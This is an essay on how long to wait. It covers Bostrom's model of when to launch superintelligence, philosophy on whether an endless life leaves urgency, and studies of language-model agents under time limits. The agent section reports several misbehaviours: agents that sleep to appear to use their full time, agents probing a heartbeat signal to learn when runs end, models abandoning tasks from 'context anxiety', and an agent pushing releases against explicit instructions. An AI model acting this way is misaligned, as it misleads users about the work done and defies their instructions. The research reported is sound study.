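### How long mortals should wait

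People lose more by waiting than an ageless AI does. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want somebody to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He assumes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that stops ageing, and that a failed one would kill everybody. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

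In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is roughly how long they would live if they always faced a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death. If the only choice is to launch now or never, a launch with probability $x$ of disaster raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times1{,}400>40,$$

so any risk below about 97 per cent is acceptable on this test.

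A safer launch may be possible later. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before a launch and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one. Let the risk of disaster start at $p_0$ and fall continuously at a rate $r$. The date that gives people the most expected years of life is

$$t^*=\frac1r\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or at once if this is negative. People should wait as long as the fall in the risk of disaster is worth more to them than the chance of dying before the launch.

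The table applies this formula to a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Life expectancy after a successful launch is 1,400 years in every row.

| Expected years left without superintelligence | Best delay | Risk of disaster at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 years | 48% |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 32% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 200 | 24 years | 4% |
| 1,000 | 50 years | 0.3% |

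Somebody with ten years left should accept almost the full initial risk, because most of the benefit of a safer launch would come too late. A population that expected to live 1,000 years could wait until the risk was tiny. Expecting death rates to fall can also justify a longer wait, even before they do. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years. They could then wait 50 years with less risk of dying than they now face in ten.

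The best delay also depends on how quickly the risk falls. People with 40 years left and an initial risk of 50 per cent should wait 9.4 years if the risk falls each year by 10 per cent of its current level. If it halves each year, they should wait only 3.9 years, because the risk soon becomes small. If it falls by 1 per cent a year, they should launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay.

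Impatience can make people want to wait longer, which is the opposite of its effect on the owner of the ever-improving wine. Most of the extra years lie far in the future, so discounting reduces their value more than it reduces the value of the life people already have. Pure time preference of 3 per cent a year lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The effect can reverse if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

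In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety improves fastest just after developers have built an AI that could become superintelligent, because researchers can then study the real system. The best strategy is often to develop the AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, people do better by basing the launch date on the results than by fixing it in advance. They can launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones.

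No single launch date suits everyone. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people with poor lives have less to lose, so their own interests favour an earlier launch. Some old people would still prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, and some young people would accept a risk for their parents' sake. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off generally sets an earlier date.

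The argument is weak in how it counts lives. Bostrom allows the risk of disaster to be read as the expected share of people who die at the launch. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of the population would pass the 97 per cent test, because the survivors' 1,400 years would bring the average to 56, above the present 40. Few would accept that trade on behalf of everyone else. Bostrom also considers a version in which each extra year of life adds less than the one before. This lengthens the waits somewhat but does not address the objection to sacrificing some people for others.

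A larger disagreement is over whose interests count. The calculation includes only people who already exist, and Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for separate work. In 2003 he gave those generations full weight and argued that even a small gain in safety was worth a far longer wait. Many people alive today also care whether humanity survives them, but the formula gives that no weight. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

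Ordinary medical research could also end ageing. If it did so before superintelligence arrived, people would move down the table, and the case for an early launch would weaken. When the two death rates are equal, the formula gives no finite launch date, because a launch would add no years of life and would always carry some risk. Bostrom points out that people who never died might still want to launch eventually, without an extremely long delay, if they discounted the future, life after the launch would be much better, and safety kept improving.

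Mortals can also postpone a launch forever. Bostrom imagines that the people in charge are never very old or very ill, so each group prefers to wait a few decades. By then, a new group is in charge and has the same reason to wait. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but a single dominant developer or an international body that controls the date might keep postponing the launch.

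## Elina Makropulos: whether an endless life leaves any reason to act now

Bostrom's officials could keep postponing a launch because none of them expected to die soon. An undying person might also postpone everything, since there would always be time later, or might run out of things worth doing. Philosophers discussing these worries often begin with Elina Makropulos, the ageless singer in Karel Čapek's 1922 play.

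### Three centuries at the age of 42

In the play, Elina's father, a physician at the court of the emperor Rudolf II in Prague, gave her an elixir that adds 300 years to a life. By the 1920s she is a famous soprano who calls herself Emilia Marty, and the elixir is wearing off. She tracks down the recipe, finds that she no longer wants another dose, and lets a younger woman burn the recipe.

Elina does not age while the elixir lasts, but she could presumably die in an accident, and she needs a new dose every 300 years. Her search for the recipe is the most urgent thing she does in the story, and it has a deadline only because she will die without another dose.

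The philosopher Bernard Williams made Elina Makropulos a standard example with his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case*. In his account, she had been 42 for 300 years. He thought she was bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her.

Williams relied on a distinction between conditional and categorical desires. A conditional desire is one a person has on the assumption that they will be alive, such as the desire for a good meal or a roof over their head. It gives them no reason to stay alive, just as wanting an umbrella if it rains is no reason to want rain. A categorical desire, such as the desire to finish a book or see justice done, does not depend on that assumption, so it can give a person a reason to stay alive.

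Williams claimed that categorical desires run out. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, finds two requirements in his argument. The future person must be the same person, which Williams seems to have thought requires sharing some categorical desires, and the future life must offer some hope of satisfying the desires the person has now. Over a long enough life, someone who keeps the same categorical desires will satisfy them or stop caring about them and have nothing to look forward to, while someone who keeps acquiring new ones will eventually become somebody else.

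Williams's requirement about identity makes Elina herself hard to describe, because by that test the bored woman in Prague is not Elina if her categorical desires have all gone. People also probably don't think of identity this way. Mitchell-Yellin cites a 2014 study by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols in which people imagined meeting an acquaintance again after forty years. They were more likely to call the acquaintance a different person after a change in moral traits, such as losing the ability to tell right from wrong, than after a change in preferences, memory or personality.

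Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, suggests that at any time a person tries to unify only a limited stretch of life, with its current projects and commitments, and that this stretch moves forward over time. Someone of 50 has usually outgrown the plans they made at 15 and cannot say what they will care about at 85. An endless life could be a series of overlapping stretches, with no one set of desires lasting throughout.

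Whether someone's desires run out also depends on what they want. In *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?*, published by Big Questions Online, the philosopher John Martin Fischer expects that immortal people would not run out of projects. By the time a reader had finished every novel now worth reading, people would have written more. People could also keep enjoying pleasures such as food, music and sex if they left enough time between them.

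Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, is less confident, because a particular person may be able to care about only a finite number of pursuits, even if the number of pursuits is infinite. Someone may listen to opera for years to share a grandmother's passion and still not take to it. A musician who wants to master every instrument could keep inventing new ones, but the new instruments might stop being interestingly different. A painter who always wants to improve on her best picture has a safer goal, because each success gives her a new picture to improve on.

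Forgetting might help too. Belshaw (2015) points out in *Immortality, Memory and Imagination* that boredom requires a powerful memory. But Gorman suspects that people would remember the pursuits that had interested them most, and that some would find it futile to master chess again if they knew they had done it before. Gorman concludes that nobody can be confident of enjoying an endless life. Calculating the expected value doesn't settle whether to drink the elixir, because even a 3 per cent chance of an infinitely bad outcome has an infinitely bad expected value.

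A person can be bored without lacking urgency, or the reverse. A reader with an endless supply of good novels that never go out of print would not be bored, but would have no need to read any of them today. Elina is bored and has no wish to answer the offers to sing that she receives, but she still has deadlines because the offers lapse if she does not answer.

### Scheffler's argument from limited time

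Samuel Scheffler makes the argument about urgency in his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he agrees with Williams that living forever is undesirable, although he thinks it reasonable to fear death. His own reason for rejecting immortality, from the lecture *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, is that people can stay confident that what they do is worthwhile only if they will die.

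1. Whatever a person does takes time that could have gone to something else.
2. People die, so their time is limited, and they will never do some of the things they pass up.
3. They therefore have to decide which things matter most and put those first.
4. Setting priorities in this way is a large part of what it is to value anything.
5. Someone who could never die would have unlimited time, and could always do later whatever they passed up today.
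6. Such a person would not need priorities, and it is unclear whether values would guide them at all.

Scheffler calls time "the ultimate scarce resource", and he thinks an endless life would contain no decisions of the kind that people make now.

He has in mind a person who cannot die under any circumstances, which is not the life that most advocates of life extension want. Danaher, writing for the IEET, thinks some of the argument would still apply to people who had only stopped ageing, since they would face fewer threats than people do now. Ferrero stresses, by contrast, that a person who might live for ever but could die tomorrow has far more to lose than a mortal does.

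Scheffler also argues that life's division into stages and the meaning of ideas such as harm, risk and safety depend on death. Ferrero replies that an endless life could reach maturity and stay there, and that pain and betrayal are losses however long the victim will live.

### Options that close for good

The weak point in the argument about time is step 5, which moves from unlimited time to unlimited chances. As *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality* (Oskam and Buben 2026) points out, even Scheffler concedes in a footnote that some scarcity of time would remain without death. Scheffler thinks death imposes the scarcity that matters most. Ferrero thinks what matters is whether opportunities are scarce, and that death is only one cause of their scarcity.

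Ferrero pictures a life as a route through a network of branching paths, where each choice opens some paths and cuts off others. If a path is gone for good and nothing on the remaining paths can replace what it offered, the choice has a permanent opportunity cost. Ferrero calls this "structural scarcity". It does not depend on how many options there are or how good they are. Someone with two dreadful options is choosing under scarcity if taking one means losing the other for ever, but not if they can go back and take the other one later.

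The opposite of scarcity is abundance, which requires three conditions.

1. Choosing one option costs the agent none of the others, either because they are perfect substitutes or because any option the agent passes up will be available again.
2. The agent can afford mistakes and delays.
3. The agent has enough time and ability to go through all the options in any order, even after allowing for mistakes and delays.

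A mortal can meet all three. Suppose a man of 40 wants only to read twelve books, which are already on his shelf, and each takes him a month. He needs one year and can expect about forty. He can start next spring, or abandon a book halfway and begin it again, and still finish them all. He will die, but he has no need to read anything today. (If he would enjoy rereading them for the rest of his life, his time is short after all, because every further reading is something else to fit in.)

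A finite life need not entail scarcity by Ferrero's own account of abundance, though he writes at one point that it does. Death makes time scarce for people who have more to do than they have time for, which includes nearly everyone.

Opportunities can be scarce even in an endless life. Suppose a composer invites an ageless singer to appear in the first performance of a new opera. She will have endless other evenings to sing, but this is her only chance to sing in that first performance.

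| | Options stay open or have substitutes | Options close and have no substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mortal | The man with twelve books can wait | A couple who want a child cannot wait for ever |
| Undying | A reader of novels that never go out of print can wait | The singer must accept before the first night |

Ferrero credits earlier versions of this point to the philosophers Niko Kolodny and Connie Rosati. Kolodny, in comments included in Scheffler's book, pointed out that time can be scarce in a life that never ends. Ferrero adds that time is scarce then only because the opportunity is scarce. Rosati described the closing of opportunities as "a kind of mortality that arises repeatedly within a life". Richael (2023), in *Immortality and Regret*, repeats Rosati's example of having a child, which people can do during only part of their lives. The example shows that a deadline can fall long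 before death, but ageing sets this deadline, so an ageless person might escape it. Richael's own example of an ageless person with mortal friends applies better to an endless life, because the friends' deaths limit the time she can spend with them.

### A hard choice that can wait

Ferrero's account explains why an undying person would still have real choices to make, but it is less clear that she would have to make them soon. Suppose Elina can go through one of two doors. Both will stay open until she chooses one, and then the other will lock for ever. She has reason to compare them carefully, and she may regret what she gives up. But if what lies behind the doors will still be there unchanged, she loses nothing by deciding in a hundred years, and she may learn something useful in the meantime, so the irreversibility of a choice is often a reason to delay it.

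If one of the doors will lock by itself tonight, she has to decide today. By delaying, she would lose something she could never recover, which Ferrero's second condition rules out. The fact that an undying person cannot have everything is enough to answer Scheffler on priorities and values. But Ferrero can show that such a person would have a reason to hurry only if some options also lapse while she waits. The invitation to the first night is one such option, because the performance will go ahead without her.

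### Whether everything comes round again

An endless life might still abolish scarcity if every missed chance returned. The immortals in a story by Jorge Luis Borges know that, given infinite time, everything happens to everyone. In that case, a singer who missed an opera's first night could wait until somebody wrote the same opera again. Ferrero agrees that such a life would have little room for urgency or regret, but he finds that philosophers who describe immortality this way simply assume that everything returns.

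Infinite time alone doesn't guarantee that a missed chance will return. Someone who counts upwards from 1 for ever never says "1" again. If the chance has a constant 1 per cent probability of returning in each century, it will return eventually with probability 1. But if the probability is 1/4 in the first century, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the total is only 1/2, so there is at least an even chance that it never returns. The probability could well shrink in this way if the world kept moving further from the conditions that produced the chance.

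Random wandering gives another example. A walker who picks a direction at random at every corner of an endless street grid is certain to return to the start eventually. On a three-dimensional grid, where the walker can also move up or down, the chance of ever returning is only about 34 per cent, because there are more directions in which to drift.

Ferrero distinguishes three models of endless life. In the "combinatorial" model, every possible combination of circumstances eventually occurs. In the "cyclical" model, the same history repeats. This may help the singer less than it seems to, because if her choices repeat too, she misses the first night in every cycle. In the "directional" model, the paths keep branching, and at least some of those she doesn't take never come back. Infinite time is compatible with all three models, which is enough for Ferrero's claim that an endless life with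 permanent losses is conceivable. Ferrero does not claim that our universe would allow one.

The objection is harder to dismiss for a mind with a fixed memory. With $n$ bits of memory, it has only $2^n$ possible states, so in an endless life it must eventually return to one it has been in before. Returning to an earlier state could at most make the singer forget that she had missed the first night. It would not bring that night back, because the night was an event in the world outside her mind.

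The options might also run out. The philosopher Aaron Smuts argues that undying people would have fixed abilities and would eventually accomplish everything they could. Nothing would then be urgent, because they could do the few things left at any time. Ferrero asks why their abilities should stay fixed, and why even people with fixed abilities could not have an endless project. Even if Smuts is right, such people would have deadlines like everyone else until their options ran out.

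An endless life might still not be good. The options that close may all be bad, and Ferrero allows that good things might run out. He is wary of the claim that friendship or art could never lose its value, because people have known them only in finite lives.

### Outliving what one values

Mitchell-Yellin thinks philosophers have worried too much about what would happen to an immortal person's desires and too little about what would happen to the world. He proposes replacing desires with values in Williams's argument. Someone who wants a watch has no reason to keep wanting it once they have it, but someone who values the watch still wants to protect it, minds when it gets scratched, and sees good reason to care for it. People therefore don't stop valuing something just because they have it.

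The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun doubts that this is enough, because people may lose the capacity to engage with something that is still valuable. Mitchell-Yellin answers with the examples of lifelong baseball fans and a woman who has loved the same husband since she was eighteen. He admits that it is unclear how much such cases can show about an endless life.

Valuing has a different weakness because it depends on the thing's continued existence. A person can sensibly want something that does not exist and try to create it, but on Mitchell-Yellin's account nobody can sensibly value a watch that has been melted down, because nothing is left to look after. An undying person will outlive friends, landscapes, buildings and careers. If something has a 1 per cent chance of being lost each year, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting through Elina's three centuries. Mitchell-Yellin considers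 such losses a more serious threat to a meaningful endless life than satisfied desires.

The same losses also create urgency. Someone who values a forest that may burn down has a reason to protect it now, but that reason is gone once the forest has burned. In a world where nothing could be lost, an undying person would have secure values but much less reason to hurry. To have both lasting values and deadlines, an undying person needs new things to care about as the old ones disappear, and must still be able to care about them. Fischer is optimistic about the supply of new things, while Gorman doubts that everyone could keep taking an interest in them.

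Oskam and Buben object that Scheffler treats time too abstractly when he compares a life without an end to a circle without a circumference, as though someone could inspect a life from outside. They prefer the French philosopher Henri Bergson's account of time as people live through it, a continuous flow that nobody can stop or reverse. Nobody experiences their own life as complete, because nobody experiences being dead. An undying person would therefore live in time much as mortals do, with a past they could not change and a future still open. Oskam and Buben argue that time would remain scarce because it keeps flowing and nobody can pursue every project at once.

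But the flow of time can't create urgency by itself, because time also flows for the man with twelve books, and he can still leave them until next spring. Their more useful point, which Kolodny also makes, is that some projects have built-in deadlines. For example, nobody can become the world's greatest hot-dog eater after the last hot-dog-eating contest. They add that missing such a chance might be worse for someone who cannot die, since a mortal's regrets end at death.

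### A toothache cannot wait

Some urgent things have no deadline. Fischer points out that people in severe pain would take little comfort from knowing that they will live forever and that the pain will eventually subside. They want it to stop now. A lonely person likewise has a reason to look for company today.

Suppose an undying patient has a toothache that causes 1 unit of suffering a day until a dentist treats it, and the treatment causes 10 units. The total is 10 units if the patient goes today and 15 after a five-day wait, and it grows without limit if the patient never goes. The patient should therefore go today, even without discounting the future and even if the dentist will be available every day forever. Ferrero accepts that pain is a loss in itself, whatever happens later. If he replied that a day without toothache is an opportunity that is lost when the day ends, it would follow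 that people hardly ever live in abundance, because almost any day could have been better.

Delaying a lasting pleasure causes a similar loss. Richael considers two friends who will both live for ever but could have met ten years earlier. She argues that regretting the delay makes sense when one looks at any particular moment of their lives, even though infinity minus ten is still infinity. The overtaking criterion supports her, because at every date after they meet, the friends have had ten fewer years together than they could have had.

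An undying person might also be impatient. Oskam and Buben mention the philosopher Preston Greene's suggestion that people who lived for ever would still prefer good experiences to be near and bad ones to be distant, which would be pure time preference.

Fischer concedes that an endless life might make it harder to begin the projects that make people who they are, since people tend to put them off even now. Gorman similarly warns that people who need a deadline to get started might procrastinate forever. If an ageless novelist cares only about having written a great book at some point, and could write it equally well at any time, she loses nothing by waiting another century. If she also always expects to be a better writer later, she is in the same position as the owner of the ever-improving wine. But she has a reason to start now if the person she most wants to read the book is 80, or if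 she enjoys writing.

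## Language-model agents given time limits

Language-model agents do not age, but the people who use them can set deadlines for their tasks. These agents run on language models, which are programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They can also use tools such as a web browser.

### What could end

A language model's "lifespan" could refer to the stored model, a single run or the context window. The stored model is a file of numbers that a company produces by training. It does not wear out, and anyone who keeps a copy could run it in a century, so it is an agent without a finite lifespan in the same sense as any other program with many copies.

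A run starts when a user gives the model a task and ends when the agent stops or somebody stops it, often after minutes or hours. The context window is the text that the model can hold at once, including the user's instructions and what the agent has since read and written. How full it is depends on the number of tokens, regardless of how quickly they arrive.

An agent can continue past a full context window by replacing older text with a summary, so the window limits its memory more than how long it can run. The end of a run is also less final than a death, because a new run of the same model can continue the work from any saved files. But if nobody starts another run, the agent faces temporal scarcity: it has no further chance to improve the work, even if the stored model survives.

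Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *AgentTime* that a language model has no internal clock. It has to infer the time from its context, for example from timestamps or a tool that reports the time.

### Asked to work for an hour

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected 222 tasks from 18 existing tests of AI systems, ranging from science questions to large software projects. They added one instruction to each task, telling the agent to work for the full length of a stated period. Each agent attempted each task three times, with a different period each time. The longest period for a task was usually 16 times the shortest, and across all tasks the periods ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check the time, stop early or run over.

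The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from OpenAI, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Typical factor by which a run missed the request | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |

Most of Astra's misses were small overruns. Fable ran over on 79 per cent of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89 per cent of the longest. Most of the gap between Astra and Fable remained when the researchers ran each model in the other's software, so it comes mainly from the models rather than the software.

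Fable's working time depended more on the task than on the request. On open-ended work, such as improving a program that can always run better, asking for 16 times as long made it work about 8.5 times as long. On the other tasks, the same increase made it work only about 1.6 times as long.

Agents that finished on time did not always work until the end. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 on-time runs in which Astra had used tools to carry out a task. In 11 of them, Astra was still changing its result or running a job it needed in the last fifth of the run. In 24, it rechecked finished work. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then used a command to sleep. Fable had only four on-time runs with tool use, and it worked until the end in all of them.

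Extra time seldom helped. Astra's longest attempt scored the same as its shortest on 64 per cent of tasks, higher on 23 per cent and lower on 13 per cent. More time should rarely make work worse, so chance probably explains some of the lower scores and some of the improvements. Fable improved on about as many tasks as Astra did, with far less added working time. These figures don't show how large the improvements were, and stopping early can lower a score substantially. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36 per cent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 per cent when asked to work for an hour.

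An agent can therefore obey a time limit without having any use for the time. If it had a use for an hour, it would keep working as long as more work was likely to improve the result, and after that it would have no reason of its own to continue. An agent with no other task loses nothing by waiting, unlike the go player, who could have started another game. But the user gets the result later than necessary and may wrongly assume that the agent spent the whole hour on it.

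Astra's punctuality also depends on reading clocks. When the researchers asked it how long each task would take with no time limit, its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9. All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their actual median times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. After finishing a task, Sol could say how long it had taken to within about 7 per cent, but its typical error grew to a factor of more than five when the researchers removed timestamps and similar clues from the transcript.

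An agent with a clock can still overrun a time limit if it doesn't check the time. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the time. It then paced itself as if the 75 seconds had just started, and answered after 15 minutes.

Some agents may investigate when their runs will end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a September 2026 report by Sydney Von Arx and colleagues about agents that appeared to come from internal OpenAI runs. These agents used an outside "heartbeat" signal to find out when their runs would stop. Knowing the stopping time would help with almost any long task, so looking for it does not show that an agent wants its run to continue. But it would also help a hostile AI decide whether it had time to wait.

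### A deadline that costs the deal

Astra and Fable faced no direct penalty for missing the requested time, but the agents in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) lost the deal if they ran out of time. Two copies of a model played a manager and a job candidate, who had four, five or six minutes to agree on terms such as salary and holidays. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this. In one version they learned the time limit only at the start, while in the other each message also showed how many seconds were left.

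The chat version of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4 per cent of negotiations without a countdown of the time left and 32 per cent with one, in 300 negotiations of each kind. The offers were about equally generous in both versions, but the agents accepted them much more often with the countdown. With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, the agents reached a deal in at least 98 per cent of negotiations.

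The agents could therefore negotiate well and respond to a limit, as long as the limit was a number of messages. They could also have estimated how much time had passed from the words they had exchanged, all of which they could see. At 150 words a minute, five minutes allows at most 750 words.

The agents closed even more deals than with the countdown when every message told them that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. This reminder was the same throughout, so it gave no information about how much time was left. The countdown may therefore have helped partly by prompting the agents to hurry. But repetition alone was not enough, since repeating the original time limit in every message raised GPT-5.1's rate of closing deals only from 2 to 7 per cent.

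The researchers also told agents to work out the elapsed time before each move. The table shows the percentage of deals that three models closed.

| What the agents had | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 chat | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit, stated once | 43% | 2% | 16% |
| The limit and an instruction to track time | 56% | 36% | 14% |
| The limit and a countdown | 70% | 24% | 35% |

The instruction helped GPT-5.1 more than a countdown did, but slightly hurt GPT-5 mini. The countdown made a statistically significant difference in only five of the ten models and settings. Some models closed almost no deals either way, so their results are weak evidence of how they handle time. The study also didn't compare the models with people, who may lose track of a time limit too if they hear it only once.

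### Training a model to use its time

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, gave models a timer and tested them under time limits. GPT-5.1 finished only a third of a set of competition mathematics problems when given three quarters of the usual time. On graduate-level science questions, it finished 48 per cent in time and used the timer on only 8 per cent.

Time limits can also change which model does best. When models had one to two minutes to play the text adventure game *Detective*, with no delay between moves, one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) outscored versions with 14 and 32 billion because it was faster and could make more moves. When each move took about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number of moves, and the largest did best because it chose better ones. The go player faced the same trade-off between playing quickly and playing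 well.

Ma and colleagues then trained a model to manage its time. An answer that came after the limit $T$ earned nothing. A correct answer at time $t$ earned the normal reward plus a bonus proportional to

$$\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{T}\right).$$

The trained model finished 53 per cent of the mathematics problems within the shortened limit, compared with 30 per cent for an untrained model of the same size.

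However, this formula also rewards delay. A correct answer earns 71 per cent of the bonus if it takes half the available time and the full bonus if it takes all of it. A model trained this way has an incentive to fill the time even when it has nothing useful left to do. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that training models to follow instructions about duration could improve their control over how long they run. If the training rewards only elapsed time, it could also encourage them to sleep instead of working.

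### Running out of room

An agent can also hurry because it misjudges how much of its context window is left. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, called this "context anxiety" after seeing it in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Fortune (2025), the model began summarising its work and making quicker decisions as it approached its limit. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it had plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but too low.

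Cognition stopped the model from rushing by turning on a version with a million-token context window but capping its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally even though it could not use the extra room, so its rushing had depended on its estimate of where the limit was.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied the effect with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, so 12 disks take 4,095. Six models had enough room to write out the full solution to every puzzle, but they sometimes gave up and wrote that the solution would be too long.

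The researchers used a panel of language models to identify such statements. They appeared in 73 per cent of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66 per cent by DeepSeek R1, but only 11 per cent by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 per cent by Gemini 2.5 Flash. After allowing for differences between models and puzzle sizes, the researchers found that answers with signs of context anxiety were correct 15 percentage points less often. Correct answers with these signs were 54 per cent longer than correct answers without them.

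When models showed context anxiety, they overestimated the number of tokens they had used by about 24 per cent. Otherwise they underestimated it by 19 per cent. Igbinedion and colleagues think that models abandon a task because they overestimate its length. But they asked for the estimates after the models had answered, so the results do not show whether the overestimate or the abandonment came first. Cognition's trick is better evidence that an estimate can cause the haste, because it changed the apparent limit without adding usable room.

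Further training reduced the problem. The researchers trained a smaller model on correct solutions that contained no complaints about length. On seven-disk puzzles, which were not in its training examples, the rate of context anxiety fell from 63 to 34 per cent. Accuracy improved much less, rising on five-disk puzzles from 77 to 83 per cent, which is only two more correct answers out of 30. Training on all correct solutions, including those with complaints, reduced the rate of context anxiety to 47 per cent.

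Like the funding agency near its deadline, an agent that expects its context window to fill up has a purely instrumental reason to finish quickly. Context anxiety therefore does not require worry or fear of ending, despite its name. The agent makes a mistake only when it misjudges the limit or the length of the task.

### Hurrying without a deadline

A software developer's account, published by O'Reilly, describes an agent that pushed for a quick release when it had no deadline. The developer was using Anthropic's Claude Cowork to manage an open-source project and had told it to fix every outstanding problem before the next release. Over about six weeks, the agent suggested more than a dozen times that they release the software now and leave some fixes for later. In five of those cases, the instruction against this was still in the conversation. Once, the agent quoted the instruction accurately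 and proposed postponing some of the work anyway.

When the developer asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that "the pressure was self-imposed" and that there was no deadline. The developer did not treat this as reliable evidence of the cause, because language models can give plausible reasons that have little to do with what produced their answers.

After comparing several conversations, the developer concluded that the agent always ended its replies by offering to do something next, which during a software release usually meant offering to ship the software. Another researcher suggested that the agent could not leave a question open, and that it closed problems by postponing them to a future version. The developer then told the agent to end its replies when the work was done, without proposing a next step. The habit did not return in its original form over hundreds of exchanges, although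 the developer thinks the underlying pressure remains.

This is one person's experience, and the agent itself compiled the list of incidents. Imitation could also explain part of it. Much of what people write about software releases is about deadlines and what to postpone, so a model may write the same way in a project without a deadline.

### What models say about waiting

Researchers can measure a model's impatience directly by giving it questionnaires designed for people. The Kirby questionnaire has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Researchers use the answers to estimate $\kappa$, the steepness of hyperbolic discounting. A reward loses half its value at a delay of $1/\kappa$.

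In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave this questionnaire to several models and compared the results with published human figures. They also told some models to answer as a heroin user.

| Who answered | $\kappa$ per day | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days |
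| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 244 days |
| Human control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 days |

Judging by these answers, the models are five to eight times as patient as the control group. Qwen3-4B became about 1.6 times as impatient when it played a heroin user, which is close to the twofold difference between the two human groups.

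A more thorough test gave different results for the two Qwen models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate amount, to find where a model would switch its choice. Qwen3-4B's average $\kappa$ was 0.076, thirty times its questionnaire figure. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it chose \$31 today over \$620 in a week, and in a similar choice it cited inflation as a reason not to wait. Turning down the \$620 implies a $\kappa$ of at least 2.7, more than a thousand times the questionnaire figure.

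The reasoning did not always match the choice. In the role of a heroin user, Qwen3-4B chose \$47 today over \$924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later amount was \$925. It gave almost the same argument for taking the \$47 both times.

When Qwen3-8B played the same role and wrote out its reasoning, it chose the later payment in 22 of the 27 original questions. Its reasoning included the claim that waiting could help with recovery, and it once chose \$54 in 117 days over \$54 immediately. Real heroin patients were less willing to wait than other people, so the model was probably reproducing advice about addiction rather than predicting how patients choose.

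Other studies also find unstable answers. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini clearly shifted as instructed. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time. GPT-4o's answers were scattered, and telling it to be future-oriented could make it less patient. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B asked for less extra money when it had to wait longer, the opposite of normal discounting. The larger Qwen3-8B asked for more, as people do, but barely discounted rewards over short delays.

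Newer and larger models can be more consistent, especially when they have a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between \$20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the six-month option made sense. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 chose it every time. The small Qwen model at the centre of the study chose it only half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first.

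Without a deadline, the choices of even some of the more capable models depended on the order of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94 per cent of the time when it was listed second, but only 17 per cent when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it at least 92 per cent of the time in either order. A model can therefore handle a deadline perfectly without having any stable preference between earlier and later payments.

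### A preference or an imitation?

Opus 4.7's consistent answers are some of the best evidence for a real preference, because they do not depend on the order of the options. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found some evidence inside the small Qwen model. Adding a signal to its internal activity made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones. The model therefore has an internal representation of time that can influence its choices. But a model that was only imitating people would also need some internal way to choose its answers, so this experiment cannot show whether the preference is real.

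The evidence that language models imitate people is stronger. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini gave patient answers when asked to respond as a finance minister and less patient ones when asked to imagine living through a disaster. They also gave patient answers when told to respond as an AI, which may be another role learned from human writing. Qwen3-4B cited immediate needs to explain choosing money today, although a language model has no living expenses.

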